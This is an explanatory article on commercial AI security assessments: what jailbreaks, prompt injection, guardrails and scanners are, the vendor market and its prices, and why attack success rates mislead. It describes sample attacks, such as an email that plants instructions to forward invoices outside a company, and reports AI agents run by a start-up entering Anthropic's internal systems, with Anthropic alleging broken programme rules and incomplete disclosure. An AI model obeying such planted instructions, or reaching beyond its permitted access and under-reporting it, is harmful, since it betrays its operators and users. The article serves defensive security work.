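# Quality problems and inflated claims in commercial AI security assessments

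## What an AI security assessment is and what buyers are sold

An AI security assessment is a paid test of whether attackers can make an AI product act against the people who run it or use it. The product may be a chatbot, a search tool over company documents, or an agent, a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and other software carries them out. The assessor, the firm or team that does the testing, works by hand, with automated tools, or both, and gives the buyer a report. Firms sell these tests under names such as "AI red teaming", "LLM penetration testing" and "GenAI security audit", but buyers can't reliably tell from the name what work the assessor will do.

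### The parts of an AI product

A company might give its staff an email assistant that reads an employee's inbox, answers questions about it and sends messages. The assistant uses a language model, which on its own can only take in text and produce text. The company that runs the assistant, called the operator, writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every request, such as to send mail only to colleagues. The rest of the assistant is an ordinary web application with a login page, a database and a connection to the mail server.

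Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant what a supplier wants and tells it to reply. The application searches the mailbox and pastes the relevant messages into the model's input, along with the system prompt, the employee's request and a description of the available tools. This search-and-paste step is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A tool is a function, such as one that sends an email, that the application runs when the model outputs a call to it. Here the model writes the function's name, the recipient and the message, and the application runs the function with whatever permissions the operator has granted. The result goes back into the model's input, and the cycle continues until the task is finished. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a request to send today's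 schedule to the boss becomes two tool calls, one that reads the calendar and one that writes the email.

The weak point is the model's input. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) points out that system instructions, user messages, retrieved documents, tool outputs and stored memory all reach the model in one shared stretch of natural language. A sentence in a supplier's email can therefore influence the model much as a sentence from the operator would. Microsoft's internal AI Red Team observed in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that access to tools and higher privileges broaden the range of possible attacks and increase their impact.

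It also matters where the operator puts the safeguards. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security, warns in *AI security testing* that a control which exists only in the system prompt will not hold against injected instructions. An attacker who manipulates the model can get past a prompt that says "send mail only to colleagues", but manipulating the model is not enough if the mail server blocks outside addresses. OWASP therefore advises testers to bypass the model and send forged tool calls straight to the access-control layer. It likewise fails a search function that returns mail the employee has no right to read, even if the model then does not use that mail.

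### Attacks, guardrails and scanners

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer or operator has told it to refuse. For example, an employee asks the email assistant for a convincing fake bank notice, is refused, and then gets the notice by saying it is for a staff training course.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text the model reads so that it acts against its operator or user. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, an employee tells an assistant that its rule to email only colleagues no longer applies, then has it send the client list to a private address. In an indirect injection, someone else puts the instructions in a document, web page or email. For example, a stranger sends the employee an ordinary enquiry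 with an instruction below it to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the application includes the stranger's message in the model's input, and the model may follow the instruction.

The stranger has not stolen a password or broken into a server. Allahbakhsh and colleagues liken the assistant to a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. The attack also requires very little access. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) sets out a threat model (a statement of who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want) for such an assistant. The attacker can send emails and knows the published injection techniques, but cannot see the internals of the model or the application. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) tested such attacks on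 email agents in real use.

People use these terms loosely. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not distinguish between direct and indirect injection, and OWASP includes jailbreak attempts among the inputs for a prompt-injection test. The difference between direct and indirect injection matters in practice to a buyer because a company may trust its own staff not to abuse the assistant but cannot choose who sends them email.

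A guardrail is a filter around a model that tries to detect and block harmful inputs or outputs. For example, the operator might have a second model inspect each incoming message for hidden instructions. An attack then has to work against both models, which is harder, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues stress that such filters are heuristics and cannot guarantee stopping every attack.

A scanner is a program that sends a stock of test inputs to a system and scores the responses automatically. It can try thousands of known jailbreaks in the assistant's chat window in an hour or two, but it will miss the invoice attack unless someone has also set it up to put test messages in the inbox. OWASP asks that attack inputs enter by the same route as untrusted data and go through the same filters as in production.

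### Four services with similar names

The simplest product is a vulnerability scan, which is almost entirely automated. A technician sets up the scanner and exports the results. The software firm Netguru scanned an agent called Omega, and its *AI Security Testing Costs Overview* reports that 7,980 probes took an hour and 40 minutes. A scan shows the buyer which inputs drew a bad response at the time, but not whether an attacker could use them to do damage.

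A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, in which human testers exploit weaknesses and show what they lead to. To test the email assistant, they would plant the stranger's message, check whether the invoices left the company, and look for faults in the login page and mail connection. Allahbakhsh and colleagues value the method for this evidence, which connects a weakness to an attack path and the path to a consequence. They propose applying the same discipline to AI, so that inducing harmful behaviour counts as penetration even if no server is compromised. The attacker must have a feasible route, the threat model must be stated, the system's behaviour must be observable, and the attack must damage something the system is there to do. By that standard, a clumsy reply drafted by the assistant would count only as an error.

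A model may respond differently to the same input on each run, so a single success or failure means less than in conventional testing. OWASP wants findings to include the steps to reproduce an attack and the rate at which it worked, and it wants teams with skills in both machine learning and offensive security. Even a very good penetration test can prove only that certain routes into the product exist, not that there are no others, so OWASP tells testers to list the areas they did not cover as findings. The analyst firm Forrester notes in *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* that jailbreaks get press attention while infrastructure and programming interfaces often go untested because of cost.

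A red-team exercise, in the older sense of the term, tests an organisation. Specialists imitate a real adversary and may combine network attacks, deception of staff and physical entry, often without the defenders' knowledge. The email assistant would be one of several possible ways in. The report can show whether the attackers reached their goal and whether anyone noticed and responded, which neither a scan nor an announced penetration test will show.

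A model safety evaluation tests the model before anyone has built a product around it. Developers run these evaluations themselves or hire outside experts. OpenAI has used external testers since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The results show how readily the model produces harmful or discriminatory output, or assists misuse. The email assistant's operator can learn something from them about the model it bought, but they cannot cover the assistant's mailbox permissions, which did not exist when the model was evaluated.

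All four of these can be sold as "AI red teaming". Part of the confusion comes from a 2023 US executive order, which defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developers. *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, an essay by a developer who built testing tools at Giskard, a company that sells them, comments that in cybersecurity terms this is closer to a penetration test. It describes a pattern in which a firm runs a set of adversarial prompts, collects the outputs, produces a nice report and calls the exercise red teaming. It admits that Giskard's own tools made this easy, but still recommends such runs as a cheap first step for everybody.

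The German firm usd (2026), which sells penetration tests, writes in *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* that the services OWASP's buyer's guide calls red teaming are what German-speaking markets commonly understand as penetration tests. The American audit firm Schellman lists its *AI Red Teaming* service under penetration testing. One small seller calls its service a *GenAI & LLM Security Audit* but describes it as both a penetration test and AI red teaming. OWASP itself uses the term broadly, and the guide listed on its *Red Teaming* page covers model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure and runtime behaviour.

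Practitioners also disagree about what AI red teaming is. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at contract red-teaming firms described it as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while a risk manager described it as testing in advance to keep the AI from producing harmful content. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria, so a buyer who asks for "AI red teaming" has not yet specified what to test. Automation adds to the confusion because an automated red-teaming run can be hard to tell from a safety benchmark, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes.

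### The market

Spending on AI security is growing fast, but nobody publishes a reliable figure for assessments alone. Gartner (2026), a research firm that sells market analysis, puts spending on securing AI at $2.8 billion in 2026 and forecasts $4.8 billion for 2027. The forecast does not list testing separately but includes it in AI application security, a segment worth $508 million in 2026. Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Application Security Reviews and Ratings* defines that segment as security testing, exposure management and runtime defence.

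Counts of AI security vendors vary widely by source. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), which is regularly updated, listed 457 vendors on October 14, 2026. Of these, 94 offered AI red teaming and 233 offered guardrails or similar runtime controls, both of which Prompt Security also sells. Many firms appear in several categories. OWASP's directory, *AI Security Landscape*, has 39 entries under red teaming, and Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Security Testing Reviews and Ratings* lists 17 products, several of which include runtime protection. Of the 457 vendors on Prompt Security's map, 262 were founded from 2023 to 2025. Another 143 are older security companies that have moved into AI security, some without changing their names, according to a slightly later version of the map. Acquisitions are frequent, with 19 in 2026 by mid-October.

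These firms sell anything from consulting engagements to automated platforms. In a consulting engagement, people study one product and attack it. Schellman, for example, begins with planning sessions on the system's architecture, writes attack scenarios for it, and then tests by hand and with tools. A platform is software that generates attacks and scores the results, and the buyer can run it again after every change to the product. Automation also makes it easier to test many products. Microsoft's team found fully manual testing impractical as the number of products grew, and wrote its own open-source tool, PyRIT. The two kinds of offer look alike from outside. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes many buyers who cannot tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or only run a packaged set of jailbreak prompts.

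Price information is scattered and comes mostly from sellers. Two British suppliers have posted day rates for the government's online marketplace, Razorthorn Security in its *Cybersecurity Consulting & Testing Pricing Matrix* (2025) and an unnamed supplier in *G Cloud 14* (2026). The American security consultancy TrustedSec has published typical costs for conventional red-team exercises at mid-size companies in early 2025. Contracts Finder (2024), the UK government's register of public contracts, records what one public buyer agreed to pay human experts to red-team a model.

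| Source | Service | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netguru | Automated scan of one agent | about $400 to run | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| *GenAI & LLM Security Audit* | Combined test of an LLM application | from 30,000 rupees | 1–3 weeks |
| Razorthorn Security | Web application penetration test | £900–1,150 a day | varies |
| Razorthorn Security | AI red teaming | £1,000–1,350 a day | varies |
| *G Cloud 14* | Conventional penetration test | £1,200 a day | varies |
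| *G Cloud 14* | AI penetration test | £1,600 a day | varies |
| TrustedSec | Conventional red-team exercise, focused | $40,000–65,000 | 2–4 weeks |
| TrustedSec | Conventional red-team exercise, standard | $55,000–80,000 | 4–6 weeks |
| Contracts Finder | Red teaming of a model by human experts | £160,750 | February–May 2024 |

Except for the public contract and Netguru's own measurement, these are advertised prices, and buyers may well pay something different. Both day-rate cards price AI work higher than conventional testing, by roughly a tenth to a third. At those rates, ten days of a tester's time would cost between £10,000 and £16,000. A scan costs a few hundred dollars to run, so a seller who can pass off a scan as a tester's work stands to gain a great deal.

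Many buyers order a test because someone else wants evidence of one. Schellman tells prospective clients that regular testing helps them meet standards and frameworks, and shows customers, partners and regulators that they take AI risks seriously. A smaller offer, *25 Attack Cases. One LLM Application. Five Days*, is aimed at companies whose prospective customer has sent a security questionnaire, or whose certification requires a documented penetration test. Such a company needs a document by a deadline. It may have little reason to ask how hard the assessor tried, and the customer who receives the document usually cannot check.

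Critics make four complaints about this market. Some assessors run a list of jailbreaks against a model and present the result as a security audit of the whole product. Reports give an unvalidated attack success rate, the share of attack goals that a test counted as achieved. Firms that sell guardrails also run the tests that show a need for them. Sellers relabel ordinary scanners as artificial intelligence or as specialist AI expertise, a practice critics call AI-washing.

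## What a jailbreak does and does not show about a product's security

With enough effort, attackers can jailbreak every current model, so an assessor who finds a jailbreak has learned little about the particular product. The damage an attacker can do depends on what that product can read and what actions it can take. A report that lists only jailbreaks therefore leaves out what an attacker could get, which is what the buyer most needs to know.

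Sander Schulhoff makes this case bluntly in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. He runs HackAPrompt, which began as a prompt-injection competition and has collected more than 600,000 attacks. He sells courses, a certification and private red-teaming engagements, so he competes with some of the firms he criticises. He still thinks companies should test what they deploy, but only the layer that connects the model to other software, where he sees faults such as loose data permissions. He thinks testing the model alone makes sense only for the labs that build models.

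### Origin of the "security theater" charge

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2024) criticised AI red teaming as security theater, meaning measures that look reassuring without making anyone much safer. They reviewed about a hundred research papers and six exercises that organisers had described publicly. Five tested single models or products: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was an open event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

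The organisers often gave testers only a broad aim, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour. They hoped this would produce varied attacks, but some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Harms that take more work to elicit may have gone completely untested. The organisers published examples of the testers' findings in only three of the six cases, and only one released a full dataset, of 38,961 attacks.

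Feffer and colleagues made a narrower accusation than its later use suggests. They objected to companies and policymakers who offered red teaming as an answer to every worry about model safety. They accepted that firms may do useful testing in private, and none of their six cases was a commercial assessment sold to the operator of a product. But limited time is a problem in commercial assessments too. An assessor with five days and no stated threat model is also likely to collect whatever jailbreaks are easiest to find.

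Their remedy was a list of questions for the people who run a test. Before it starts, they should settle which version of the system they are testing, which guardrails are already in place, who the imagined attacker is and what would count as success. During the test, they should ask whether the testers have the resources a real attacker would have. Afterwards, they should record who will fix each problem and how anyone will check that the fix works.

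Testing of the largest models has improved since then, mainly because testers now measure how much work a jailbreak takes. Reporting has improved less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers who find a jailbreak still have no safe and reliable way to tell the developer. By mid-2026, a US executive order had set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but developers could still decline to take part, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

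### Whether attackers can still jailbreak every model

Jailbreaking took very little effort in 2024. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that the UK government's AI Safety Institute tested several unnamed models and found all of them "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks". Some gave harmful answers even when the testers did not try to get around the safeguards.

The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, was still finding weaknesses in every system it tested in late 2025, but they took much longer to find. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the later one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable report finds* (2025) describes the same change as an increase from minutes to several hours in the time needed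 to find a universal jailbreak, which gets around a model's safety rules in general and not just for one request.

The improvement is uneven within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers had focused on a small set of very dangerous requests. Davies says this is why a developer can truthfully report that a new model is robust while users are already posting its toxic output online.

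Two models did much better in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. It jailbroke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of either for less than an estimated $14,000.

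Neither result means the model is unbreakable. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*. Anthropic then updated its safety classifier and said the new version blocked that exploit in over 99% of cases. The UK institute had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within hours, and OpenAI added further detection systems to GPT-5.6.

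So it is still reasonable to believe that someone with enough time and money can jailbreak any model, though the best-protected ones now take considerable effort. Schulhoff makes the stronger claim that automated tools will always find thousands of prompts that work against any model. FAR.AI's result contradicts that for the most dangerous requests on the two strongest models. Schulhoff's claim is probably still close to the truth for insults, discriminatory remarks and bad advice, the harms that an assessor of a company chatbot is most likely to try to elicit.

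### What a buyer learns from a jailbreak

A finding is informative about a product's quality only if it would have been less likely with a better product. Suppose that half of all company chatbots are badly built, and that a competent assessor finds a jailbreak in all of those and in 98% of the well-built ones. Buyers who hear that the assessor found a jailbreak in their chatbot should raise their estimate of the probability that it is badly built from 50% to about 50.5%. These figures are invented, but the critics' argument depends only on the two rates being close.

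The same arithmetic supports replying to the critics that the effort a jailbreak takes can separate products even when the existence of one does not. Suppose the assessor also reports how long the jailbreak took, and that assessors find one within an hour in 80% of bad chatbots and 20% of good ones. A jailbreak within the hour then raises the buyer's estimate of the probability that the chatbot is bad from 50% to 80%. Effort differed widely in FAR.AI's test, from $300 to $14,000.

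Buyers can't easily guess the effort from a model's general quality, either. Davies reports that capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A company choosing between two models for a new assistant would benefit from knowing such figures before it signs a contract.

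However, a measurement of effort on one kind of request may not apply to another. If a bank's chatbot resists questions about biological weapons for five hours but starts insulting customers after ten minutes, the five-hour figure is of little use to the bank. The figures also describe the effort needed to discover a jailbreak. Once someone has published it, the next attacker needs almost no effort to use it until the developer responds.

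Schulhoff doubts that extra effort deters anybody. In live challenges he ran on guardrails, participants took a bit longer but kept going until they got through. However, these people had come to break the guardrails, so their persistence is poor evidence of how a bored customer or a criminal with easier targets would behave.

Even when the finding is informative, the buyer may be unable to act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Schulhoff says that nobody can be confident of having patched a model. Both can be true because a developer can block one exploit and leave many similar ones open. But in both accounts the developer has to make the repair, and a company that rents the model can only report the finding to the developer, change its own prompt and filters, or switch to another model.

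### Three products with the same weakness

Schulhoff claims that in 99% of cases a company that deploys a chatbot, a document search or an agent need not worry about prompt injection and jailbreaks. He gives no data for that figure and attaches conditions to it: the chatbot has no tools or databases behind it, the documents have the right permissions, and any code the agent writes runs in an isolated sandbox without access to outside data. To know whether a product belongs to the 99%, an assessor has to check those conditions, and a list of jailbreaks doesn't show whether they are met.

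**A public chatbot without data access.** This chatbot answers questions about a company's products and can't look up customer records or take any action. Schulhoff would tell its operator not to worry. A user who tricks it into writing hate speech could have got the same text from ChatGPT or a model downloaded from the internet, and only the model's developer can prevent that.

Schulhoff's argument deals better with harm to the world than with harm to the company. In January 2024 the parcel firm DPD switched off part of its chatbot after a customer got it to swear and write a poem about how bad the firm was. Forrester lists preventing such embarrassment as a business reason for red teaming, along with customers who want safety reports and regulators who demand governance. Schulhoff himself sees some use for a narrow guardrail, such as one that keeps a chatbot from discussing competitors.

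Legal harm is a weaker reason to buy a list of jailbreaks. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The passenger had simply asked a question, without attacking the chatbot. An operator worried about this kind of liability needs someone to check the chatbot's ordinary answers.

A jailbreak can also hurt an operator who had no part in it. CybersecAsia reports that after the Amazon researchers' discovery, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls, which led to a temporary global shutdown of Fable 5. The Associated Press describes a government directive to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5. Its account mentions concern about a "potential security issue" that in Anthropic's view did not warrant such a step, but it does not mention a jailbreak.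 Anthropic complied with the directive by disabling both models for all customers. Any chatbot that ran on Fable 5 would have stopped working, however carefully its operator had tested it.

Suppose a company's document assistant answers staff questions about internal files, and someone has left the payroll folder open to everyone. Schulhoff says that document assistants raise no concern about jailbreaks, but he adds that the data must have proper permissions, which it lacks here. An employee who asks what a colleague earns may get the answer without a jailbreak. An assessor who spends the week trying to make the assistant say offensive things could easily miss this.

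A jailbreak would be a data breach in a product where the operator has tried to protect the payroll folder with a line in the system prompt, which is the kind of control OWASP warns against. If the product had correct permissions, the same jailbreak would be a nuisance. To tell the two cases apart, the buyer needs a report that states which files the assessor extracted.

Schulhoff also does not address who writes the documents. If the assistant searches files that customers upload, an outsider can plant instructions in one of them and distort the answers staff receive, even when every permission is correct.

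Schulhoff agrees that the email assistant is dangerous. His example is similar to the invoice attack, but he adds that the assistant may also carry out the user's genuine request, so the user notices nothing.

He reports that agents were much easier to attack than chatbots in his team's studies, probably because the rules agents must follow are much harder to teach. A developer can train a model never to discuss bombs, but an email assistant has to send mail on some occasions and not on others. So the critics' argument is not a reason to ignore jailbreaks in agents, where the same weakness that lets someone get a rude poem from a chatbot can make an agent send an email it shouldn't.

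The assessor still has to find out what the email assistant can do once it follows an attacker's instructions. One defence, CaMeL, limits the assistant to the permissions that the user's request requires, so if the user asks for a summary, the assistant cannot send anything. Schulhoff first wrote that CaMeL fails when a task involves both reading and sending. In February 2026 he added a correction, saying that he had mischaracterised the design and that the attack he described does not work against it. If the correction is right, two email assistants that run on the same vulnerable model could differ greatly in what a stranger's email can make them do.

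Schulhoff expects the danger to grow. He wrote that nobody had yet seen a really damaging prompt injection, partly because few companies had deployed agents and partly because the agents were not very good. As companies give their chatbots more tools, more of those chatbots will resemble the email assistant rather than the harmless chatbot, so his 99% figure should fall.

### Vendors' tests of newly released models

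Security vendors often publish a test within days of a model's release, and these tests are public examples of jailbreak-only assessments. In January 2025 Cisco published *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models*, written with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. The team randomly selected 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and used an automated method to jailbreak DeepSeek R1, a new Chinese model. All 50 attacks succeeded, at a total cost of less than $50. Cisco concluded that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have made the model less safe, and recommended that companies use third-party guardrails, which Cisco sells in a product called AI Defense.

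Cisco's comparison with other models is more informative than the headline figure of 100% for R1. The same attack succeeded in 96% of cases against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86% against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26% against OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 was clearly worse than o1-preview, but it failed on seven more of the 50 prompts than GPT-4o, which many companies were already using.

Cisco tested R1 on its own, outside any company's application. The harmful requests covered subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation, where the victim is usually someone other than the operator. A company planning to build a document assistant on R1 could learn from the test not to rely on the model to refuse anything, but not whether the assistant would leak documents.

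SPLX, a start-up that sold automated red teaming and runtime protection, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It ran more than 1,000 attack prompts against the model with no system prompt, with a basic one, and with one that SPLX had strengthened using its own tool. SPLX concluded that GPT-5 without a system prompt was nearly unusable for companies, and that the older GPT-4o held up better, especially with a strengthened prompt.

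Testing several configurations was a good idea because it showed how much the results depend on the operator's choices. But the harshest verdict applied to the model without a system prompt, a configuration that hardly any company would put in front of customers. SPLX also scored "business alignment", roughly whether a model keeps to the task its operator has set, but a model without a system prompt has no such task. Testing these three configurations also could not show what an attacker would reach through a particular customer's tools and data.

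Both vendors sold a remedy for the weakness they reported. That is a reason to read their advice with care, but it doesn't make their measurements wrong. FAR.AI sells no guardrails, but it has a cause to promote, and it launched its leaderboard together with a proposed minimum standard for safeguards. Like the vendors' tests, its test covers models and doesn't show what happens in any given product.

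### The software around the model

Forrester, which sells the full version of its research on red teaming, calls it a mistake to save money by not testing infrastructure and the systems that build and release software. One interviewee suggested a check: "replace the word 'AI' with any software, and you would assess these controls." Buyers can expect to pay from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of everything from the model to the infrastructure.

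The lower figure is far more than the $400 or so that Netguru spent on running a scan, though the two are not directly comparable because a paid engagement also includes set-up, interpretation and a report. The price range helps explain why jailbreak lists sell. A buyer with $25,000 can afford an automated test of the model's responses, but may never find out what else a $200,000 assessment would have covered.

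Forrester sees a use for jailbreaking at an early stage. An attack on a prototype won't give a full picture of the risk, but it can reveal a design flaw and help a security team get money for more thorough work. These are sensible reasons to commission a jailbreak test, as long as nobody later presents the result to a customer as an audit of the finished product.

Recent findings suggest that many security flaws lie outside the model. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The researchers bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services and found ways that flaws in AI tools could expose private networks. Developers had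 fixed the five flaws that the firm had made public, but many of those it had reported privately had not yet been fixed. Noa Hen, a co-founder of the firm, said businesses should ask whether attackers can leak their data, take over user accounts or run code on their servers. A company could be vulnerable to all three attacks even if it has an excellent record of resisting jailbreaks.

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded only months before, got into Anthropic's internal systems without going through Anthropic's model. Cathedral was working under a programme through which Anthropic lets outside researchers test its systems. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral's AI agents got in through third-party software for tasks such as sales and human resources. The agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts,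 and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the intrusion was. In its draft report, Cathedral presents it as a wake-up call for American companies because weak points in ordinary business software were enough to endanger one of the most advanced organisations in the country. Anthropic confirms that the researchers entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. It says they saw some business contact details and basic account records but no customer conversations, source code or model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model). Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it cut off access the same day.

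Anthropic and Cathedral also dispute how Cathedral behaved. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Washington Post* investigation, reports Anthropic's complaint that the start-up exaggerated the national-security implications, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Anthropic also says the researchers spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and turned to the third-party tools only after that failed. If so, Cathedral's claim of 12 hours leaves out much of the work.

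Both companies had money at stake. Tangermann (2026) notes in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that investors valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies had hired it. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, read the report at the *Post*'s request. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, though he called this a hard problem for every company.

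Cathedral was testing a company, whereas an assessor hired to examine one chatbot can reasonably leave the client's payroll supplier out of scope. But the dispute is about which systems the attackers entered, what they read there, and how quickly the defenders noticed, all of which a buyer can use. Anthropic would not have learned of the route Cathedral took from a list of Claude jailbreaks, however long.

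## What an attack success rate measures

An assessor who has run hundreds of attacks on an AI product usually sums up the results as an attack success rate (ASR). If the assessor tries to get an AI email assistant to do 50 forbidden things and succeeds with ten of them, the ASR is 20%. That figure depends on the assistant, but also on how many times the assessor tried each one, which 50 things were on the list and who decided what counted as a success.

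### The formula

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the common definition, which in words is:

ASR = (goals with at least one successful response within K tries) ÷ (all goals tested)

K is the attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker gets at each goal before it counts as failed. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether a response is a success.

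The name "attack success rate" is misleading because the rate counts goals, not attacks, as Alexandra Chouldechova and five colleagues at Microsoft point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A tester who sends 1,000 prompts to pursue 50 goals and achieves ten of those goals reports a rate of 20%, even if 990 of the prompts failed.

Some testers calculate the success rate per attempt. Franco (2026) did this in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, when testing Anthropic's models at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Against Opus 4.8, tree search, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting its prompts and drops the unpromising ones, produced confirmed jailbreaks in 8.5% of attempts. Fixed tricks, such as encoding the request in base64, succeeded in 0.17%. Franco made six times as many attempts with the fixed tricks as with tree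 search, so pooling all four families of attack gives a rate of 2.0%. Without the fixed tricks, it would be 6.2%. An assessor could therefore lower the reported rate by adding more attacks that no longer work.

Counting by attempt and counting by participant can give very different success rates for the same event. In contest figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, participants broke a model in 2.8% of their 5.7 million attempts, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. Gray Swan, which also sells red teaming, labels each rate on the tracker with its unit, such as "per attempt".

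### What the rate is supposed to estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues compare ASR with survival rates in medical trials. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These rates are facts about the patients in the trial, and doctors use them to estimate survival in a wider population. To call the new treatment better, doctors also have to decide whether three-year survival is the right measure, since side effects and cost may matter too.

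An ASR is likewise an estimate, in this case of the probability that an attacker will achieve a goal drawn at random from all the goals that matter. To define that probability, an assessor needs a threat model that states what counts as success, which goals matter, and what the attacker can do. For the stranger who writes to the email assistant, success might mean that a confidential document leaves the company. The goals would be the documents an outsider might want, and the stranger might be able to send 15 emails but see nothing of the system.

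Two ASRs can be compared fairly if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one would unfairly favor the new treatment, because its patients have less time to die, and adding more patients would not fix this. The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately measure the probability it is supposed to estimate. A trial that recorded deaths carelessly would fail this condition even if it followed both groups for three years.

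No medical journal would accept a comparison of two-year with three-year survival. Chouldechova and colleagues show that AI researchers publish the equivalent quite often.

### How the attempt budget changes the rate

Suppose an attack has a probability p of succeeding on any one try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it fails K times in a row is (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works only once in a hundred tries then gives these rates:

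| Tries per goal | ASR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 392 | 98% |

The attack and the product are the same in every row.

The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison by Huang and colleagues, who proposed a jailbreak that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the model's text generation settings. They tried 49 settings with eight responses each, or 392 responses per request, and had a scoring model pick the most promising one. Against Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, they reported an ASR of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for GCG, an older method that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. They concluded that their method was more effective.

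But GCG got only one response per request, while the other attack got 392 tries. The 500 steps GCG first spent searching for its string partly offset this difference. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which GCG could also use 392 of the strings it found during its search and would succeed if any of them worked. GCG might still lose that test, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

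They then reran the experiment with 49 responses for every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% across almost all settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 rose with the temperature, which controls how random the output is. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try. But it also raised others from almost no chance to a small chance, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

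Some elaborate jailbreaks may work mainly because they get many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large study by Chu and colleagues and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. At a temperature of 2.0, 83% of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88% with a similar number of tries, and many of the others had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

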